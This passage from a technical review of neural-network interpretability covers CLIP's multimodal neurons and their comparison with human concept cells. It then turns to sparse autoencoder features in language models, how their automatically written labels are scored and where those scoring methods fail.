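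Goh and colleagues tested some units by changing their activity. They first calculated which units contribute most to phrases such as "I feel jealous". They then gave the network a blank image, raised the activity of the top unit for each phrase and confirmed that the match with the emotion word improved. It is not very surprising that these units can affect the output, because their layer feeds almost directly into it. The test also doesn't show how much the model relies on these units when it processes a real photograph.

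"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" describes a classifier that used an average of only three CLIP units per ImageNet class. The correct class was among its five best guesses 56.4% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. A few units can therefore carry a lot of information about a class, although full classifiers do far better.

*Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) reports that it is difficult to measure a neuron's importance in CLIP's vision transformers by removing it, because many neurons carry the same information. The paper instead calculates only what each neuron adds to the output through later attention heads. When tested on a whole layer, ordinary ablation hid much of what the layer does. Accuracy on ImageNet was 52.3% when the researchers fixed the layer's neurons at their average activity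 and let the rest of the network react. It was 29.6% when they fixed only the contributions that pass through the later heads.

By this measure, each neuron matters for fewer than 2% of images, but 2% of ImageNet's images is equivalent to 20 of its 1,000 classes. Gandelsman and colleagues described each neuron's contribution as a weighted sum of words or phrases and found that many neurons combine unrelated concepts. One contributed to both "yacht" and "cabriolet", a type of car.

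They used these combinations to predict the model's mistakes. To make CLIP confuse dogs with deer, for example, they looked for words that shared neurons with "deer" and had an image generator draw dogs together with the things those words describe. Of 100 such pictures, CLIP mistook an average of 22.7 for deer, compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons. For four other pairs of classes, the attacks succeeded 5–8% of the time. The extra meanings therefore affect the model's answers, at least for groups of neurons, since each attack used 100 neurons.

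Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, studied a larger version of the design that Goh and colleagues had examined. Several attention heads take input from each unit in the last convolutional layer, and each head can turn the unit's activity into a different contribution to the output. If every unit stood for one thing, a single direction in the output should capture its contribution. Replacing each unit's contribution with its best single direction lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 70.7% to 66.9%. Doing the same for each unit-head pair did not lower accuracy.

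A unit paired with a head can be more specific than the unit alone. Unit 624 contributed most to pictures of butterflies, and its pairing with one head contributed most to clothing with butterflies on it. Some pairs were still polysemantic. Different heads use the same unit's activity differently, so even a correct label for what excites a unit can leave out how the network uses it.

### Compared with human concept cells

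Magyar and Collins wrote that a direct test of whether a brain cell responds to a single concept "appears impossible", because it would take an enormous number of stimuli. Researchers can run such a test on a CLIP unit, since presenting that many stimuli takes only computing time.

| | Human concept cells | CLIP units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stimuli | About 90 to 150 pictures in a typical screening session | Millions of images, with several hundred labelled by hand for each of a few units |
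| Units within reach | 993 in the 2005 experiment, 1,415 in the 2026 sleep study, out of roughly a billion neurons | All 2,560 or so in the layer |
| Names | Written and sometimes spoken | Written, as pictures of words |
| Test against chance | Comparison with 99 random groups of pictures in 2005 | None published for the Spider-Man or Trump unit |
| Intervention | None in the main experiments | Raising single emotion units, and later removing heads or whole layers |

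Niediek and colleagues point out that any cell that stayed silent in their study might have turned out to be a concept cell if they had shown the right picture. CLIP removes this uncertainty because researchers have access to every unit and can keep searching until they find what excites it. But the same freedom makes it easier to pick out impressive cases, and the human experiments were stricter about this. Quian Quiroga and colleagues applied one test for invariance to all their responsive units and reported how many failed, whereas Goh and colleagues chose which units to examine closely.

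Responses to names are hard to compare between brains and CLIP. In the sleep study, 27% of the selective units also responded to the written name. Goh's "majority" counts units with any evidence of a response across forms, and a unit can qualify by responding to the word "spider" instead of a character's name. CLIP's image units also respond only to images, and their associations are fixed once training ends. Some human cells respond to spoken names, and Arruda and Quian Quiroga describe a recent study in which cells for particular people became active again when patients encountered a pronoun referring to those people. Concept cells also fire when a patient merely recalls something, and they can begin to respond to a newly associated person within hours.

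Goh and colleagues avoid calling their units grandmother neurons because the units also respond to associated things. They worry that even the term "concept neurons" would lead people to read too much into the units, and prefer to compare them to topics. Human concept cells can also respond to associated people, but a cell that responds to two such people usually responds about equally strongly to both, whereas the Trump unit responds much more weakly to Pence than to Trump.

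*Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) reports that models trained on both images and text, such as CLIP, match hippocampal activity in brain scans better than purely visual models do. Scans cannot pick out single cells, so the study compared overall patterns of activity and could not match any CLIP unit with a concept cell.

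## Sparse autoencoder features and tests of their labels

Some neurons respond to unrelated things. One CLIP neuron, for example, contributes to both "yacht" and "cabriolet". Many researchers explain this with superposition, the idea that a layer stores more concepts than it has neurons. If they are right, most concepts cannot have their own neuron. Since 2023, much of the search for units that detect a single concept has therefore moved from neurons to features that a second network learns.

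### Superposition

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) starts from the hypothesis that a network represents each concept as a direction in a layer's activity. A layer with *n* neurons can have at most *n* directions at right angles to one another, but far more that are almost at right angles. Two random directions of length 1 typically have an overlap (dot product) of about 1/√*n*, or 0.1 for a layer of 100 neurons.

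Suppose such a layer stores 3,200 concepts in random directions, and each concept is either absent or present with a strength of 1. Measuring the activity along one concept's direction gives 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, plus interference from the others. If 20 others are present, the interference is typically about √20 × 0.1 ≈ 0.45, so the concept is usually still detectable. If 500 are present, the interference is about 2.2, which is too large for the concept to be detected reliably. Superposition therefore works only when few concepts are present at once, which is plausible for language because most concepts are rare.

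Each neuron in this layer contributes to thousands of directions, so it will respond to many unrelated concepts. But such polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, because rotating a layer also makes its units respond to mixtures of concepts, without increasing the number of concepts the layer stores.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the concepts' directions. It takes the layer's activity, **x**, and computes the activity of each feature as

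*f*ᵢ = ReLU(**w**ᵢ · **x** + *b*ᵢ),

where **w**ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are learned weights. It then rebuilds the layer's activity by adding up the features' directions, **d**ᵢ, in proportion to their activity:

**x̂** = **c** + *f*₁**d**₁ + *f*₂**d**₂ + …

Here **c** is a learned constant. Training minimises the average over many texts of

loss = |**x** − **x̂**|² + λ × (*f*₁|**d**₁| + *f*₂|**d**₂| + …).

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second is an L1 penalty like the one that selected the sentiment neuron, and it keeps most features at zero for any given text. It includes the length of **d**ᵢ because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by shrinking the activities and lengthening the directions.

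In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied this method to a one-layer language model and claimed that it recovered features that each respond to a single concept. According to Templeton and colleagues, Bricken's team concentrated on features for clearly defined sets of tokens (words or pieces of words), such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. The team could then calculate how much more likely those tokens were when the feature was active.

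The 2024 work applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. The researchers trained autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity. In the largest autoencoder, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

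### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

One feature responds to both mentions and photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. To grade the feature's specificity, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 examples that activated it. A score of 0 meant that the label had nothing to do with the text, 1 that it was vaguely related to the text, 2 that it was loosely related to the highlighted words, and 3 that it cleanly identified those words.

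Claude 3 Opus judged the strongest activations to be highly consistent with the label. Weaker activations were less specific and also occurred for other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. Precision is also highest for the strongest activations of CLIP's Trump unit. Templeton and colleagues chose these features because they were easy to interpret, so the ratings do not represent features in general.

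The ratings also leave out examples that the feature misses. The researchers found it hard to measure the hit rate rigorously, partly because they couldn't easily collect an unbiased sample of text about a concept. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Greek, Korean and Vietnamese. In every example they showed, the Golden Gate feature had the highest average activity of all the features. This is good evidence that the feature responds to the bridge across languages. But these sentences name and describe the bridge, so the test doesn't show whether the feature also responds to passing or indirect references.

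When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its maximum activity, the model began to write that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The feature can therefore influence the model's output in a way that fits the feature's label. But that level of activity never occurs naturally, so the experiment doesn't show how much the model relies on the feature when it processes text about the bridge.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" reports a more thorough test of what else activates a feature that responds to errors in computer code. The feature was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, on division by zero and on invalid inputs, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. Raising its activity on correct code made the model invent an error message. Lowering it on faulty code made the model predict the output the code would have produced without the error.

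### Absorption

The sparsity penalty can directly cause a hit rate below 100%. Chanin and colleagues described this problem, called feature absorption, in 2024. Suppose a layer represents most animals by a direction **a**, and dogs by **a** + **d**, where **a** and **d** have length 1 and are at right angles. An autoencoder could learn one feature for animals and one for dogs. On the word "dog", both features would have an activity of 1, so the penalty would be 2λ.

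The autoencoder could instead learn a dog feature that points along **a** + **d** and leave the animal feature off for dogs. The dog feature's activity would be √2, so the penalty would be only 1.41λ, and the reconstruction would be just as good. Training therefore favours an animal feature that responds to every animal except dogs. Its precision would still be 100%, and its strongest examples would not show that it misses dogs.

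Absorption arises when one concept always implies another, as "dog" implies "animal". *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) notes that earlier research linked absorption, and the related splitting of a broad feature into narrower ones, to the combination of sparsity and this kind of hierarchy. But splitting may not always be an artifact. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) argues that language models themselves add groups of neurons together to form more specific concepts, and that splitting partly reflects this.

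### Labels written and scored by models

Nobody can label millions of features by hand, so researchers use language models. The standard method comes from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI:

1. A model reads passages that strongly activate a unit, along with the unit's activity on each token, and writes an explanation.
2. A model that sees only the explanation predicts the unit's activity on each token of a set of passages.
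3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the real activity.

Predicting a unit's activation on every token is expensive. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), EleutherAI's system, Delphi, reduced the cost by a factor of about 150, partly by replacing this step with simpler tasks. In detection, a model uses the explanation to predict which passages activate the unit. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passages are marked, and the model evaluates whether they fit the explanation.

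A high score does not guarantee a good explanation. Huang and colleagues tested explanations from the 2023 OpenAI work for two kinds of error: a unit failing to respond to inputs that fit its explanation, and a unit responding to inputs that don't. They also tested whether the units had the causal effects that the explanations implied. Oikarinen and colleagues report that explanations with very high correlation scores had relatively low F1 scores in Huang and colleagues' test. An explanation can also score well but miss the unit's causal role. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) cites Durmus and colleagues' suggestion that automatic labels be treated only as hypotheses about what a feature represents.

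### Features in a random language model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) searched for interpretable features in language models with random weights, as researchers have done with untrained image networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they trained autoencoders on the activity of trained and randomised versions of the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then had a model label 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing.

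In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. In a control, the researchers replaced each token's input with new noise every time it occurred, and the scores fell almost to chance, so random weights alone don't produce high scores. The features also depend on each word having a consistent representation, which a random network largely preserves.

The features from random networks tended to be simple. The examples that activated one feature most strongly all contained the word "small", and those for another all contained "papers". Such a feature may detect its word very well, so its high score may be correct, even though the network has learned nothing about the word. In trained models, but not in random ones, features in later layers spread their activity over more distinct tokens than features in earlier layers.

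Heap and colleagues conclude only that a high average score is insufficient evidence that autoencoders have found learned concepts, not that autoencoders fail to find them. The gap in scores between trained and random versions was wider in their smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had found that scores distinguished the two in a one-layer model.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used random autoencoders instead of random language models. They kept each feature's direction within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 versus 0.72 for detecting chosen concepts with a single feature, and 0.73 versus 0.72 for editing facts in the model.

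A direction can still adapt a good deal within 37 degrees. When the researchers froze the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62 in one design, and the explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in another. Learning the directions therefore matters, even though most of the usual scores are nearly the same for full and restricted learning.

Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data like the example above, with 3,200 known concepts in 100 dimensions and about 20 present at a time. When some concepts were much more common than others, as in real text, all four autoencoder designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three of the designs recovered only 7–9% of the concepts, almost all from among the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an autoencoder has found the right concepts. The researchers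 describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a rejection of autoencoders.

### Scoring without reading the explanation

The number of marked tokens in a test item can reveal the answer. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for features. In passages that activated a feature, the software marked the tokens with strong activity, an average of 1.9 per passage. In passages that didn't, it marked random tokens and used a different formula to decide how many, which gave an average of 3.6.

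Across 500 features of GPT-2 small, a rule that only counted the marks in each passage achieved a balanced accuracy (the average of hit rate and specificity) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for language models given the explanations. The rule was given the number of marks in the inactive passages. A version without this number scored 0.902 on 500 new features, compared with 0.844 for the language models.

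A similar problem affects OpenAI's 2023 data, where each file lists the five passages with the strongest responses first. For 400 neurons, a rule based on the order of the passages reached an average correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4's predictions from the explanations reached 0.160.

The language models may not have used these clues. Chen found no sign that they followed the number of marks, and removing the clues did not change one model's scores. On ordinary passages without the clues, another model's predictions correlated with a feature's activity at 0.331 when it was given the right explanation and at 0.013 when it was given one for a different feature. The explanations therefore contain information about the features. But a score of 0.84 is much less impressive when a rule that ignores the explanation scores 0.97, and Chen recommends reporting both scores.

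### Adding and removing labels

The scoring formula also matters, as Oikarinen and colleagues showed in tests with missing and added labels. If 1,000 of 100,000 texts contain a concept and a unit is active on exactly those 1,000, its precision, hit rate and correlation with the concept are all 100%.

Removing a random half of the labels lowers precision to 50% but leaves the hit rate at 100%, because the unit still responds to every labeled text. Adding 1,000 wrong labels lowers the hit rate to 50% but leaves precision at 100%. Correlation falls in both cases, to about 0.71 in the first and 0.70 in the second.

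The researchers repeated this on real units from image and language models. A score passed if it fell noticeably for more than 90% of units in both tests, and in simulations with perfect units. The table lists their terms with the equivalents used here.

| Score | Units whose score fell when half the labels were removed | Units whose score fell when the labels were doubled | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
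| Precision | 99% | 0% | Fails |
| Hit rate | 46% | 100% | Fails |
| Area under the ROC curve | 53% | 100% | Fails |
| Correlation on the strongest and random examples | 88% | 60% | Fails |
| Correlation on a random sample | 99% | 100% | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99% | 99% | Passes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve, unit predicting label | 99% | 96% | Borderline |
| Area under the precision-recall curve, label predicting unit | 96% | 99% | Passes |
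| F1 | 94% | 100% | Passes |
| Intersection over union | 94% | 100% | Passes |

The area under the precision-recall curve passed when the label was used to predict the unit's activity. When the unit was instead used to detect the concept, the measure passed on real units but failed the simulations when exactly half the examples contained the concept.

The two correlation rows differ only in the choice of examples. To save money, Bills and colleagues, and later Bricken and colleagues, combined the passages that drew the strongest responses with random ones. Oikarinen and colleagues imitated this with 25 examples from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. In the example above, the 1,000 wrong labels make up 1% of the texts, so 25 random texts have a 78% chance of including none of them. When they include none, the correlation stays perfect even though half the labels are wrong. This helps explain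 why explanations with high scores did badly in Huang's test.

Another test used units with known concepts, such as the output units of a classifier. A good score should rank every correct pairing of unit and label above every incorrect one. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0, correlation on random samples did best, at 0.88, while correlation on the mixed sample reached 0.66. Cosine similarity reached 0.87, but it is very sensitive to a unit's average activity, which makes it riskier to use alone.

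### Guarantees and stability

Even a sound score is an estimate from one set of examples. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how far that estimate can be from the true value. They compare choosing a label for a unit to training a network in reverse, because the search is for a concept that matches part of a network instead of a network that matches a human concept. The same statistical theory therefore applies to both.

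Take accuracy, the share of images on which the unit and the label agree. If there are *m* possible labels and *n* random images, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* the measured accuracy of every label is within

√(ln(2*m*/*δ*) / 2*n*)

of its true accuracy. For 1,000 labels, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, this is 2.3 percentage points. The label with the highest measured accuracy is then at most 4.6 points worse than the best label on the list.

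For the area under the ROC curve, the margin also depends on the base rate. With the same numbers, it is 0.08 for a concept in 10% of images but 0.73 for a concept in 0.1% of them, which is too wide to be useful. Accuracy avoids this problem, but the guarantee only limits the error in measuring a score. Even when measured precisely, accuracy is a poor score for rare concepts, because a unit that never responds would agree with the rarer concept's label on 99.9% of images.

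To test whether labels were stable, Yan and colleagues drew 100 new samples from the same images, with repeats allowed, and relabelled each unit on each sample. For each unit, they reported a set of the most frequent labels, which together accounted for at least 95 of the 100 runs. On an ImageNet classifier, Network Dissection gave fairly stable, concrete labels. CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP to match units with words, gave more varied and abstract ones, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

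The paper proves that such a set contains the right label with at least a certain probability, provided that the right label is on the list and outscores every other label by a fixed margin. The proof also assumes that the 100 runs are independent, although they all reuse the same images. Resampling one collection also cannot reveal a problem like the one in BERT, where a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the source of the text.

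### Simpler methods and ordinary neurons

In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues compared autoencoder features with simpler methods for detecting concepts in 113 classification tasks. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports that the features did no better than standard logistic regression on the model's activity. Methods that learn from labelled examples are also often better than autoencoder features at steering a model's output. But these methods need someone to name the concept in advance, whereas an autoencoder can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for.

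The case for features also depends on how they compare with neurons. Templeton and colleagues found that for 82% of features in their smallest autoencoder, no neuron in the preceding layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. Claude 3 Opus also predicted the activity of 100 random features significantly better, on average, than that of 100 random neurons. But the result can depend on how interpretability is measured. In the image model DINO, *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) found that the original units scored higher than autoencoder features on one measure and lower on another, which was based on written explanations.

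In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that some earlier studies compared features with the wrong units. In each block of a language model, a nonlinear function produces the neurons' activations, and a linear map then mixes them into the block's output. Those studies used the mixed outputs instead of the neurons. Yamins and Nayebi's theory predicts special axes for the neurons but not for the outputs.

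The researchers looked for the smallest set of units that would let Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". They held all other units at their average activity and measured how much of the model's preference for the right form remained. Using individual neurons instead of outputs that combine many neurons made the set about 100 times smaller. With a better method for estimating each unit's influence, about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, and neurons did as well as autoencoder features. This shows that a few neurons can account for most of the model's preference on a simple grammatical task, but not that each of them stands for one concept.

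Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons with transcoders, relatives of the sparse autoencoder that predict a block's output from its input using sparse features. They counted only the 50 or so most active neurons at a time and treated positive and negative activity as separate features. The examples that activated a neuron most strongly were about as easy to interpret as those for a transcoder feature. Examples from a neuron's whole range of activity were clearly harder to interpret, and this drop was smaller for transcoder features.

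The transcoders were also much better than neurons at detecting particular two-word phrases. For 75.6% of 1,500 phrases, the text that most activated the chosen feature contained the phrase. For neurons, the share was close to zero in ordinary models and 20.1% in a model with many more neurons. But on a standard set of concept-detection tasks, neurons matched or beat the features in all eight comparisons.

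Many of the features were closely aligned with a single neuron. In the later layers of 13 transcoders, such features typically accounted for around half of all feature activity. In one model, they were active about a third as often as their neurons, which suggests that the transcoder kept the neurons' more specific responses and left out many of the others.

When the researchers retrained a transcoder with about 32,000 features from a different random start, about 94% of the features that matched a neuron reappeared, compared with about 9% of the rest. A feature that doesn't reappear may still detect its concept well, but it is harder to argue that it is one of the model's own units rather than one of many possible ways to describe the model's activity.
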